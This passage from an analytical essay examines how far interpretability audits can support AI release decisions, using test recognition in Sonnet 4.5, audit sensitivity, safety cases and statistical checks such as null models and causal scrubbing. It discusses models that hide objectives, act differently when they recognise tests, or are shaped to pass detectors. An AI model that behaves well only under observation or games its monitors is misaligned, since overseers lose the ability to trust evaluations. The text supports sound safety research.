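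A claim that a particular mechanism explains the problem needs more evidence, because investigators have to rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same result. Anthropic says it doesn't yet understand the mechanism behind its result for Sonnet 4.5, but suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. However, a direction that combined two concepts, or some loss of reasoning ability, could produce much the same transcripts. For some purposes the mechanism doesn't matter. For example, a developer who learns that good results depend partly on the model recognising tests can build more realistic ones.

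The hardest claim to support is that no such problem exists, because it covers every input the model might receive and every form the problem might take, including forms nobody has thought to look for. When Anthropic examined which features had changed during Sonnet 4.5's training, it found none related to deception or secrecy. This is mildly reassuring, but an SAE can miss rare features, a label can be wrong, and a deceptive tendency might not have a feature of its own. The tendency might also have been present from the start of the comparison and not grown since. The system card calls the experiments "far from airtight" and says that finding nothing does not rule out deception.

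How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends mainly on the audit's sensitivity, the probability that it finds a problem that is there. Let *p* be the probability of a hidden objective before the audit, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that the audit reports an objective in a model without one. If the audit finds nothing, the probability becomes

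p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and an audit has a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The audit detects 60 of the 100 and misses 40. It wrongly flags 45 of the other 900 models and clears 855. Of the 895 models it clears in total, 40 have a hidden objective, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model has one from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. The table compares this result with those for other sensitivities, at the same starting probability and false-alarm rate.

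| Sensitivity | Probability after finding nothing | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 91.4% | 1.0% | 67% |

If an audit catches only one hidden objective in ten, a clean result barely changes the probability that a model has one, however thorough the report looks. An alarm from the same audit nearly doubles that probability and gives investigators something specific to test further, which a clean result does not.

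The figures in this example are invented, because nobody knows the sensitivity for a real model, and success rates on planted objectives varied greatly with how the objectives were planted. Sensitivity also varies by problem, so an audit that reliably finds flattery might almost never find a plan that the model acts on once a year.

### How far to rely on interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, such as tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. His best argument is that developers need a test that is separate from training. Training rewards models for behaving well in situations developers can observe, so it might produce a model that behaves well only in those situations. If developers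 examine a model's internals but don't train on what they find, the model is less likely to pass just by appearing to behave well.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit a few months later gave this argument some support, since the behavioural score of 0 per cent did not reveal a dependence that investigators could test only by examining the model's internals. Anthropic has since made such investigations a regular part of its system cards. It mostly uses them there to qualify other evidence, though, a smaller role than Amodei hoped for, and the target date is now close. It is also hard to keep a test separate from training once developers act on its results. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes a section on contamination and "Goodharting" in its discussion of training.

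Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* in 2025, shortly after Amodei's essay. He argued that neither behavioural tests nor current interpretability methods, which leave too much of a network unexplained, can give high confidence that a model isn't deceptive. He proposed using interpretability as one layer of protection among several, so that other methods might catch what it misses. He asks much less of interpretability than Amodei does. A method with mediocre sensitivity can still be useful if its failures differ from those of the other layers.

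The value of an extra layer depends on that condition. Suppose two audits each have a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, two clean results lower the probability of a problem from 10 per cent to about 1.9 per cent. If both audits always give the same answer, the probability stays at 4.5 per cent after the second. Since Nanda wrote, test recognition has given a concrete reason to worry about shared failures, because it can distort many kinds of behavioural test at once. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar worry that the evaluators' agreement might reflect shared assumptions, since they came largely from the same family of models. The paper argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but it does not argue that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

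Nanda and his colleagues took the practical approach further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which described a change in their research at DeepMind. They had become less hopeful about reverse-engineering whole networks, and proposed to start from a safety goal, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest method that might work. The argument for this approach is that it exposes failures, because a readable explanation counts as a success only if it improves performance on the task. One of the paper's examples is the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, which suppressed a direction by simple subtraction to address a question that mattered for a release.

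*Balancing rigor and utility* broadly supports the approach but objects that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice if the task stopped representing the goal. Researchers are supposed to challenge their own tasks, but the review asks who should do this, when and how. The Opus 4.6 results show why this matters. Investigators want to know how often a model recognises a test, but what they can measure is how often it mentions one. According to thezvi, suppression reduced the mentions but had little effect on unspoken recognition. If so, a researcher who counted mentions would have overestimated how well suppression worked.

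Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that detecting deception by inspecting a network was far beyond existing methods, that the same problems would often be easier to find by studying behaviour, and that apparent understanding could create a false sense of security. In 2023 interpretability had contributed little to decisions about leading models, so it was reasonable to ask whether so many safety researchers should work on it.

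That record has improved, and the Sonnet 4.5 audit is a fair counterexample to the idea that interpretability has no practical use in a release. But part of Segerie's argument has held up well. The model mentioned tests in more than 80 per cent of the tempting scenarios, so anyone reading the transcripts would have known about the problem. Studying the activations added an estimate of how much the problem affected the model's behaviour. It also provided weak evidence, which transcripts could not have given, that the model was influenced by tests it didn't mention.

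*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), objects to explaining models in terms of small parts and their connections. It argues that a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that there may be no account of its mechanisms both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. It adds that years of work have produced promising demonstrations but few methods that held up. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, by studying and controlling the patterns across many units that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

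Much of what Anthropic has done since then fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's recommendation. The Sonnet 4.5 investigators traced no circuit, and four of their 14 directions came from comparing activations on pairs of sentences. But the other ten came from an SAE, a tool more typical of the research that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise, and the investigators found some of their candidates by comparing SAE features across training. Because they traced no mechanism, nobody could say why suppression worked. Anthropic suggests that circuit-finding methods might help to explain it.

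These positions differ more over what to expect and where to put effort than over the existing evidence. None gives a good reason to treat a clean internal audit as sufficient for release. Amodei's hope could still come true, but that would require audits with a high, measured detection rate for the kinds of problem that ordinary training produces.

### Where the evidence enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports those with evidence. Readers can then see which conclusions would lose support if a piece of evidence turned out to be wrong. Engineers have long written safety cases for hazardous technology, and some AI developers and government institutes now see them as a way to decide whether to deploy an advanced model.

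Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, sets out its argument about misalignment in a similar form, with eight main claims. One is that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely. It has four supports, each with its own degree of confidence:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes that people designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
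- The processes used to train these particular models make it somewhat unlikely.
- The alignment assessment, which is where the system cards report interpretability results, makes it unlikely.

Interpretability is therefore part of one of the argument's four supports. Each support is weaker than the conclusion, so the conclusion depends on combining them, which adds less if they can fail together. Experience with earlier models comes partly from tests that those models might also have recognised. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that test recognition is more common than Anthropic believes. Other claims do not depend on the model's motives, such as the claim that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts.

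For each new model, Anthropic updates its safety argument by considering what has changed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that the company thought the alignment assessment provided weaker support for Mythos 5.2 than before because the model was more capable. It also considered a related claim about context-dependent misalignment weaker. Anthropic kept its rating because it judged that it had more evidence than the conclusion needed. The blogger tentatively agrees with the rating, but worries that by dismissing a small change in each update, a company could keep using an argument that is no longer credible. Interpretability evidence is subject to this risk because a method that is sensitive on one model may not be as sensitive on a more capable one.

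In a safety case, an interpretability result can also serve as a defeater, a reason to doubt some step in the argument, and this is often its most useful role. If the case for Sonnet 4.5 had said "the model took no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios, so it rarely takes them", the suppression experiment would have weakened that inference without casting doubt on the score. A defeater only has to show that a problem exists or is a serious possibility. Using interpretability to support the claim that no hidden objective exists requires much stronger evidence, including a credible estimate of what the audit would have missed.

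### Testing the decision-maker's understanding

People can rely on a sound safety case without understanding it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this is becoming more likely because companies are under pressure to release models quickly and AI systems now help write the documents, which can be coherent even if no person has thought them through. A finished system card or safety case used to be reasonable evidence that somebody understood the system, but it may no longer be. The paper's proposal concerns how well the decision-maker understands the decision, which involves much more than the inside of the network.

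One of the proposal's two parts, the Understanding Basis, documents why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It must show that the argument is consistent and tied to facts, and explain any conflict with outside sources. It must also list the argument's simplifications and explain why each is "true enough" for the decision. Barrett and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls such simplifications felicitous falsehoods.

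Whether a feature label is accurate enough depends on what it is used for. "Fake or suspicious content" is a rough description of one direction in Sonnet 4.5's activations. It was accurate enough to help investigators choose something to suppress, because the experiment then tested the choice. Concluding that the model has no deceptive tendencies because none of its features has a suspicious label would require the labels to be accurate and complete, and the experiment did not establish that.

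The other part is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision and gives evidence for that claim. The evidence covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself and the choice of how to frame it. For each of these, the decision-maker must be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. The decision-maker also lists what they don't understand and says whether it matters.

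Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two examples. The first was an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI agent to write its code, with the risk that the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. The second was the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they chose because the uncertainty and the stakes are much higher. They found that they could apply the method to both, and that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the safety argument and the design of the system. This is early evidence, because the method's developers ran the trial themselves. They also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet.

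Such tests could be useful for interpretability evidence even without the rest of the method. Someone deciding whether to release Sonnet 4.5 could be asked to predict how suppressing the signs of a test would change the rate of misalignment in the financial crimes scenarios. If they had read only that misalignment rose from 0 to 8 per cent, they would probably predict a rise there too, but the rate stayed at 0. Knowing how much the effect varied across directions and tests would make them less confident, and they would want to see results from scenarios closer to the model's intended use.

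## Which checks catch which failures

Anyone who relies on interpretability evidence for a release decision needs to know which errors the investigators' checks could have caught. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- *Estimation error*: the explanation depends on the random seed, the sample of data or the settings, or it looks significant only because nobody corrected for the number of tests.
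- *Misspecification*, or poor fit: even the best explanation of the permitted form answers the questions badly, so the lowest expected error is still high.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch*: researchers measure one thing and claim another. For example, they find that a probe can read a concept from the activations and report that the network computes it.

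The false result in the salmon scan was an estimation error. The table gives the main kind of failure in each of the eight cases, though several involve more than one kind.

| Case | Main kind of failure | What produced it | Would better statistics have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describable features in random networks | Mismatch | The method, and structure in the text or architecture | Yes, through comparison with a random network |
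| Patching through a dormant pathway | Mismatch | A search for any direction that changes the output | Partly: random weights exposed it, but more data would not |
| Thousands of explanations for an XOR network | Non-identifiability | Free choices of threshold and components | No |
| Features that change when a sentence is reworded | Poor fit | Training that rewards sparse reconstruction | Yes, through tests on reworded text |
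| Explanations that a model writes itself | Mismatch | Training on human text or on reconstruction | Partly, through comparison with the prompt alone |
| A lender's flattering explanation | Non-identifiability | A person with something to hide | No: it takes queries that the lender didn't choose |
| Concept bottlenecks that leak | Mismatch | Training on the concept scores and the answer together | Partly, until the leakage test becomes a target too |
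| Audits of planted objectives | Mismatch | The researchers' choice of how to plant them | Partly: other planting methods reveal the variation, but not how natural objectives behave |

In the five cases of mismatch, the measurements could be correct while the claim was wrong, and a weaker claim would have been true. For example, labels for random networks did predict when features were active, and the patch in GPT-2 did shift the model's preference. The lender was the only one in these cases who meant to mislead anyone.

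### Comparison with a null model

To test a result against null models, a researcher picks a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the real network. The researcher then builds *B* null models, applies the same method to each, and counts how many score at least as high. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the real network were no different from the B null models, its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 scores. It would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1), so that is the smallest possible *p*-value. It equals 0.048 for 20 null models and 0.0099 for 100. If three of 100 null models score at least as high as the real network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04.

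This limit matters when researchers test many layers or features at once. With 12 layers and the strictest standard correction for multiple tests, each layer needs a p-value below about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 null models. Testing every feature in one of the 73,728-entry dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained would take about 1.5 million null models. The test therefore suits a claim about one feature chosen in advance much better than a search through a whole dictionary.

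*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared probes on BERT with probes on 100 random versions of the model. At every layer, BERT's probes told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but the results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain this information, but so do the random networks, because a word's identity reveals a lot about its part of speech and some of that information survives a pass through random layers.

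Another experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's representations of their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Training the layers had therefore helped, but a comparison with guessing would also have credited them with information already in the embeddings.

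The choice of null model depends on the question. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters, while randomising everything except the trained embeddings tests what the later layers add. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained version of the network. Several of these methods need no more than one pass through the network, so they are practical for large models.

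Beating a null model is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate, because an explanation that describes the network poorly can still do it, and two incompatible explanations can both do it.

### Repetition and prediction

Repeating an analysis with new data and new random seeds exposes estimation error. Biderman and colleagues note that SAEs trained from different random starting points can learn different features, and that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in training.

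What repeating an analysis can show depends on what the researcher changes. If a feature disappears when someone retrains the SAE on the same model, the feature may be a product of the SAE. If it disappears when someone retrains the model, the finding doesn't generalise, but it may still be true of the original model. The first result is more worrying for someone deciding whether to release the original model.

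Repeating an analysis cannot expose an error that occurs in every run, such as the misleading patterns that Jonas and Kording found when they analyzed a chip running video games. A search can also return the same circuit every time while missing another that is equally good.

A researcher can also write down a prediction before running the experiment. Psychologists adopted this practice, called preregistration, after many published findings failed to replicate. It prevents researchers from trying many analyses and reporting only the most striking result. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, for example, testing a preregistered prediction about one direction at one strength would have given a less impressive but more reliable estimate than taking the strongest result from 14 directions.

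A prediction is most useful when it would probably fail if the explanation were wrong. Biderman and colleagues give the example of Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long. He predicted that a moth with a long enough proboscis lived there, and more than four decades later someone found it. A prediction that rival explanations share is much weaker evidence. Both circuits in the network with units A and B predict its ordinary outputs perfectly, so registering that prediction would not help us choose between them.

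Registration is suited to testing a hypothesis. An investigator who is still browsing features for ideas has nothing to register yet, and will need fresh data to test any idea they find.

### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for circuits. They applied them to two circuits that Tracr had compiled into networks and to four that researchers had found in trained models. Three of the tests are strict:

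- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half the inputs. Here the circuit had to win on between 40 and 60 per cent.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- *Minimality*: every connection should matter. To find out how little a useless connection matters, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those. Removing a real connection should have a larger effect than most of these removals.

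Both compiled circuits passed all three tests, but no circuit from a trained model passed the equivalence test. The circuit for induction, which continues a repeated sequence, passed the other two tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The two GPT-2 Small circuits, for the names task and for naming a later year, failed all three. The researchers could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in the names circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little effect on how well each matched the model.

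These circuits were still far better than chance. In a more lenient test, both GPT-2 circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. Another lenient test compared the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing a random set of connections. Strangely, removing the whole GPT-2 model did less damage than removing just the circuit when the researchers replaced activations with those from similar sentences, but not when they used zeros. Damage from a removal is therefore poor evidence by itself, because it depends on what replaces the missing activations.

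The equivalence test ignores the size of a difference. A circuit that scored 0.001 higher than the model on every input would fail. A circuit would pass if it scored far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no problem, and a test with few inputs is more likely to miss one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss real problems.

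Two quite different circuits could both beat random ones, so the lenient tests can't identify a unique mechanism. The independence test can help, because if a second pathway remains after the circuit is removed, the model can still do the task.

### Causal scrubbing

A hypothesis about a network implies that some changes to its activations shouldn't matter. Suppose a researcher claims that one attention head passes on only whether a sentence is a question. If that is right, replacing the head's activation on one question with its activation on any other question shouldn't affect the network's performance. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, introduced a method called causal scrubbing, in which researchers make such replacements throughout the network and measure how much of its performance survives.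 The team applied the method to induction in a small language model and to a network that checks whether brackets balance.

Causal scrubbing tests whether a hypothesis leaves out information that affects the model's behavior, which an ordinary patching experiment may not. For example, it would expose a concept bottleneck whose "red wing" score also encodes species, with one red-winged species scoring 0.91 and another 0.97. If the score carried only "red wing", swapping it between the two species would not reduce the model's accuracy. Here, the swap would make the model start to confuse them.

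A false hypothesis can still pass a test that measures only the model's average error. If the replacements raise the error by 0.2 on half the inputs and lower it by 0.2 on the other half, the average doesn't change. Checking each input separately would reveal these changes. Researchers could also choose the permitted replacements that raise the error most, instead of choosing at random.

The method also can't test whether a hypothesis is specific enough to be useful. A hypothesis that everything in the network matters permits no replacements, so it passes automatically. An appendix, *Causal scrubbing*, notes that a researcher could replace part of an explanation with a lookup table of the right outputs, and the result would be faithful but explain nothing.

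### Comparison with simpler methods

A complicated method should do better than a simpler one on at least some tasks that matter. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected that a classifier using a few readable features would ignore irrelevant patterns and so do better on unfamiliar prompts.

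Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, phrases designed to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples, then tested how well they generalised to 3,850 others with different jailbreaks and disguises. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing).

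An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A classifier using the best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half the gap.

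Some of the loss came from the SAE's reconstruction. A linear probe trained on reconstructed activations instead of the originals scored 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so an evaluation on familiar kinds alone would have missed most of this loss.

The DeepMind team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority after this and other disappointing results. Smith and colleagues also mention work by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAEs did. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) observes that earlier successes each came from a detailed study of one example, and that the comparisons varied in rigour. In its own tests on many datasets, SAEs sometimes performed best, but adding them to a set of simpler classifiers gave no consistent improvement. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random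 SAEs came close to fully trained ones on probing tests.

Some evidence favors SAEs. SAE features helped the DeepMind team notice that only their harmless prompts contained questions, a difference that a probe could have used to separate them from harmful ones. The team fixed this flaw before the comparison, which probably improved the linear probe's score. Bricken and colleagues found SAEs slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse. Goodfire argues that tests with clean labels and little change between training and use may underestimate SAEs. That criticism is less persuasive against the DeepMind study, which changed both the jailbreaks and the datasets.

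Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind Anthropic's blind audit, objected that the experiment didn't test whether SAEs find real concepts. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a classifier that generalises better, so he saw the result as evidence about the usefulness of interpretability in general more than about SAEs. In the same discussion, another reader suggested that a model's own concept might differ slightly from the "harmful intent" in the researchers' labels. A feature for the model's concept would then predict the labels less well but might predict the model's behaviour better.

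Both objections are reasonable, and they show that this check can establish that a tool that needs fewer resources does a job better, but not whether either tool's explanation is true. For example, nobody can tell from a linear probe's nearly perfect score what the probe has learned to recognise.

### When there is pressure to look good

Null models don't detect gaming, because nobody has trained or chosen a random network to look interpretable. If pressure to look interpretable raises the real network's score while the null scores stay the same, the p-value falls. A leaky concept bottleneck would easily beat a random network, and so would a credit model altered to look neutral.

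A more useful comparison would be with a network under the same pressure but without the mechanism, because a designer could then see how much of a good result the pressure produces by itself. Mahinpei and colleagues did something similar when they trained bottlenecks on meaningless concepts and still found a lot of information in the scores. A comparison network for deliberate deception is harder to build, since investigators would have to guess what the deceiver had done.

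The main protections depend on who runs a test and what its results influence. An independent auditor with full access can stop a developer, as it can a lender, from reporting only the most favourable explanation, but even an honest auditor may misjudge a model that has been altered to look good.

Developers should also keep at least one method out of training and use it only for testing. Even if the method is kept out of the reward, producing new versions of a model until one passes has much the same effect as training on it. Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of deceptive models. If every version is deceptive and the results are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the first ten will pass.

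A method reserved for testing also has to differ from those used in training. If two probes rely on the same signal, training a model against one may make the other ineffective.

### Choosing a combination

The table rates how much each check helps with each failure. The ratings are judgements based on the cases and arguments above, not measurements.

| Failure | Null model | Repetition | Registered prediction | Circuit tests | Causal scrubbing | Simpler method | Independent auditor | Reserved method |
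|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Good | Good | Good | Some | Little | Little | Some | Little |
| Poor fit | Little | Little | Good | Good | Good | Some | Some | Little |
| Non-identifiability | Little | Some | Some | Some | Some | Little | Some | Some |
| Mismatch | Some | Little | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Gaming | Little | Little | Some | Little | Some | Little | Some | Good |

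No check does well against non-identifiability, because investigators have to think of the rival explanations before they can test them. Registered predictions and causal scrubbing help somewhat against gaming because they can expose a model that training has shaped to pass a different test. They would help much less if developers trained on them.

Formal bounds can also help with poor fit, within the range of activations they cover. Planted ground truth instead measures how often the other checks succeed.

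### "This feature detects deception"

Suppose investigators find an SAE feature that a language model has labelled "deception". The feature stays inactive during a model's safety tests, and the developer wants to cite this as evidence that the model isn't deceptive. Before the claim could support a decision to release the model, the developer would need the following:

- **A definition.** "Detects deception" could mean that the feature responds to text about lying or that it responds when the model itself is lying. The claim should also specify whether fiction, role-play and honest mistakes count.
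- **A label of the right breadth.** Suppose the feature responds only to insurance fraud. Every passage that activates it involves deception, so a reader of the top examples would accept the label, but the feature would miss most lies. Oikarinen and colleagues show that asking people whether top examples fit a label can't reject one that is too broad. The F1 score and correlation are among the five measures that passed their checks.
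- **Results better than the null models'.** These should include random directions in the same model and the same SAE method on a random network.
- **Stability.** The feature, or one that does the same job, should reappear when someone retrains the SAE, and it should work across topics, languages and kinds of lie.
- **Tests against rival explanations.** The feature might respond to fiction, guilt or false statements in general. Investigators could compare cases in which the model makes the same false statement as a lie, as a mistake and as a line in a story. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a similar warning about probes, which detect correlations and need carefully chosen data.
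- **An intervention, if the claim is about causes.** A smoke alarm doesn't have to cause fires, and a detector doesn't have to cause lies. But if the developer claims that the model uses the feature to deceive, suppressing it should have an effect that the investigators predicted in advance, and suppressing random features should not.
- **A comparison with cheaper detectors.** If a linear probe or another model reading the transcript catches more lies, the developer should use that instead.
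- **Measured rates of misses and false alarms.** Catching 59 out of 59 independent lies would support a detection rate of at least 95 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For a rate of 99 per cent it takes 299 out of 299. These figures apply only to lies like the ones in the test, so the examples should come from models that learned to deceive in several different ways.
- **Freedom from pressure.** Nobody should have used the feature to train the model or to choose between versions of it, and an independent auditor should be able to repeat the whole analysis.

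If the feature had been active during the tests, investigators would need much less evidence than this to justify a closer look, because they could read the transcripts and check whether the model had lied.
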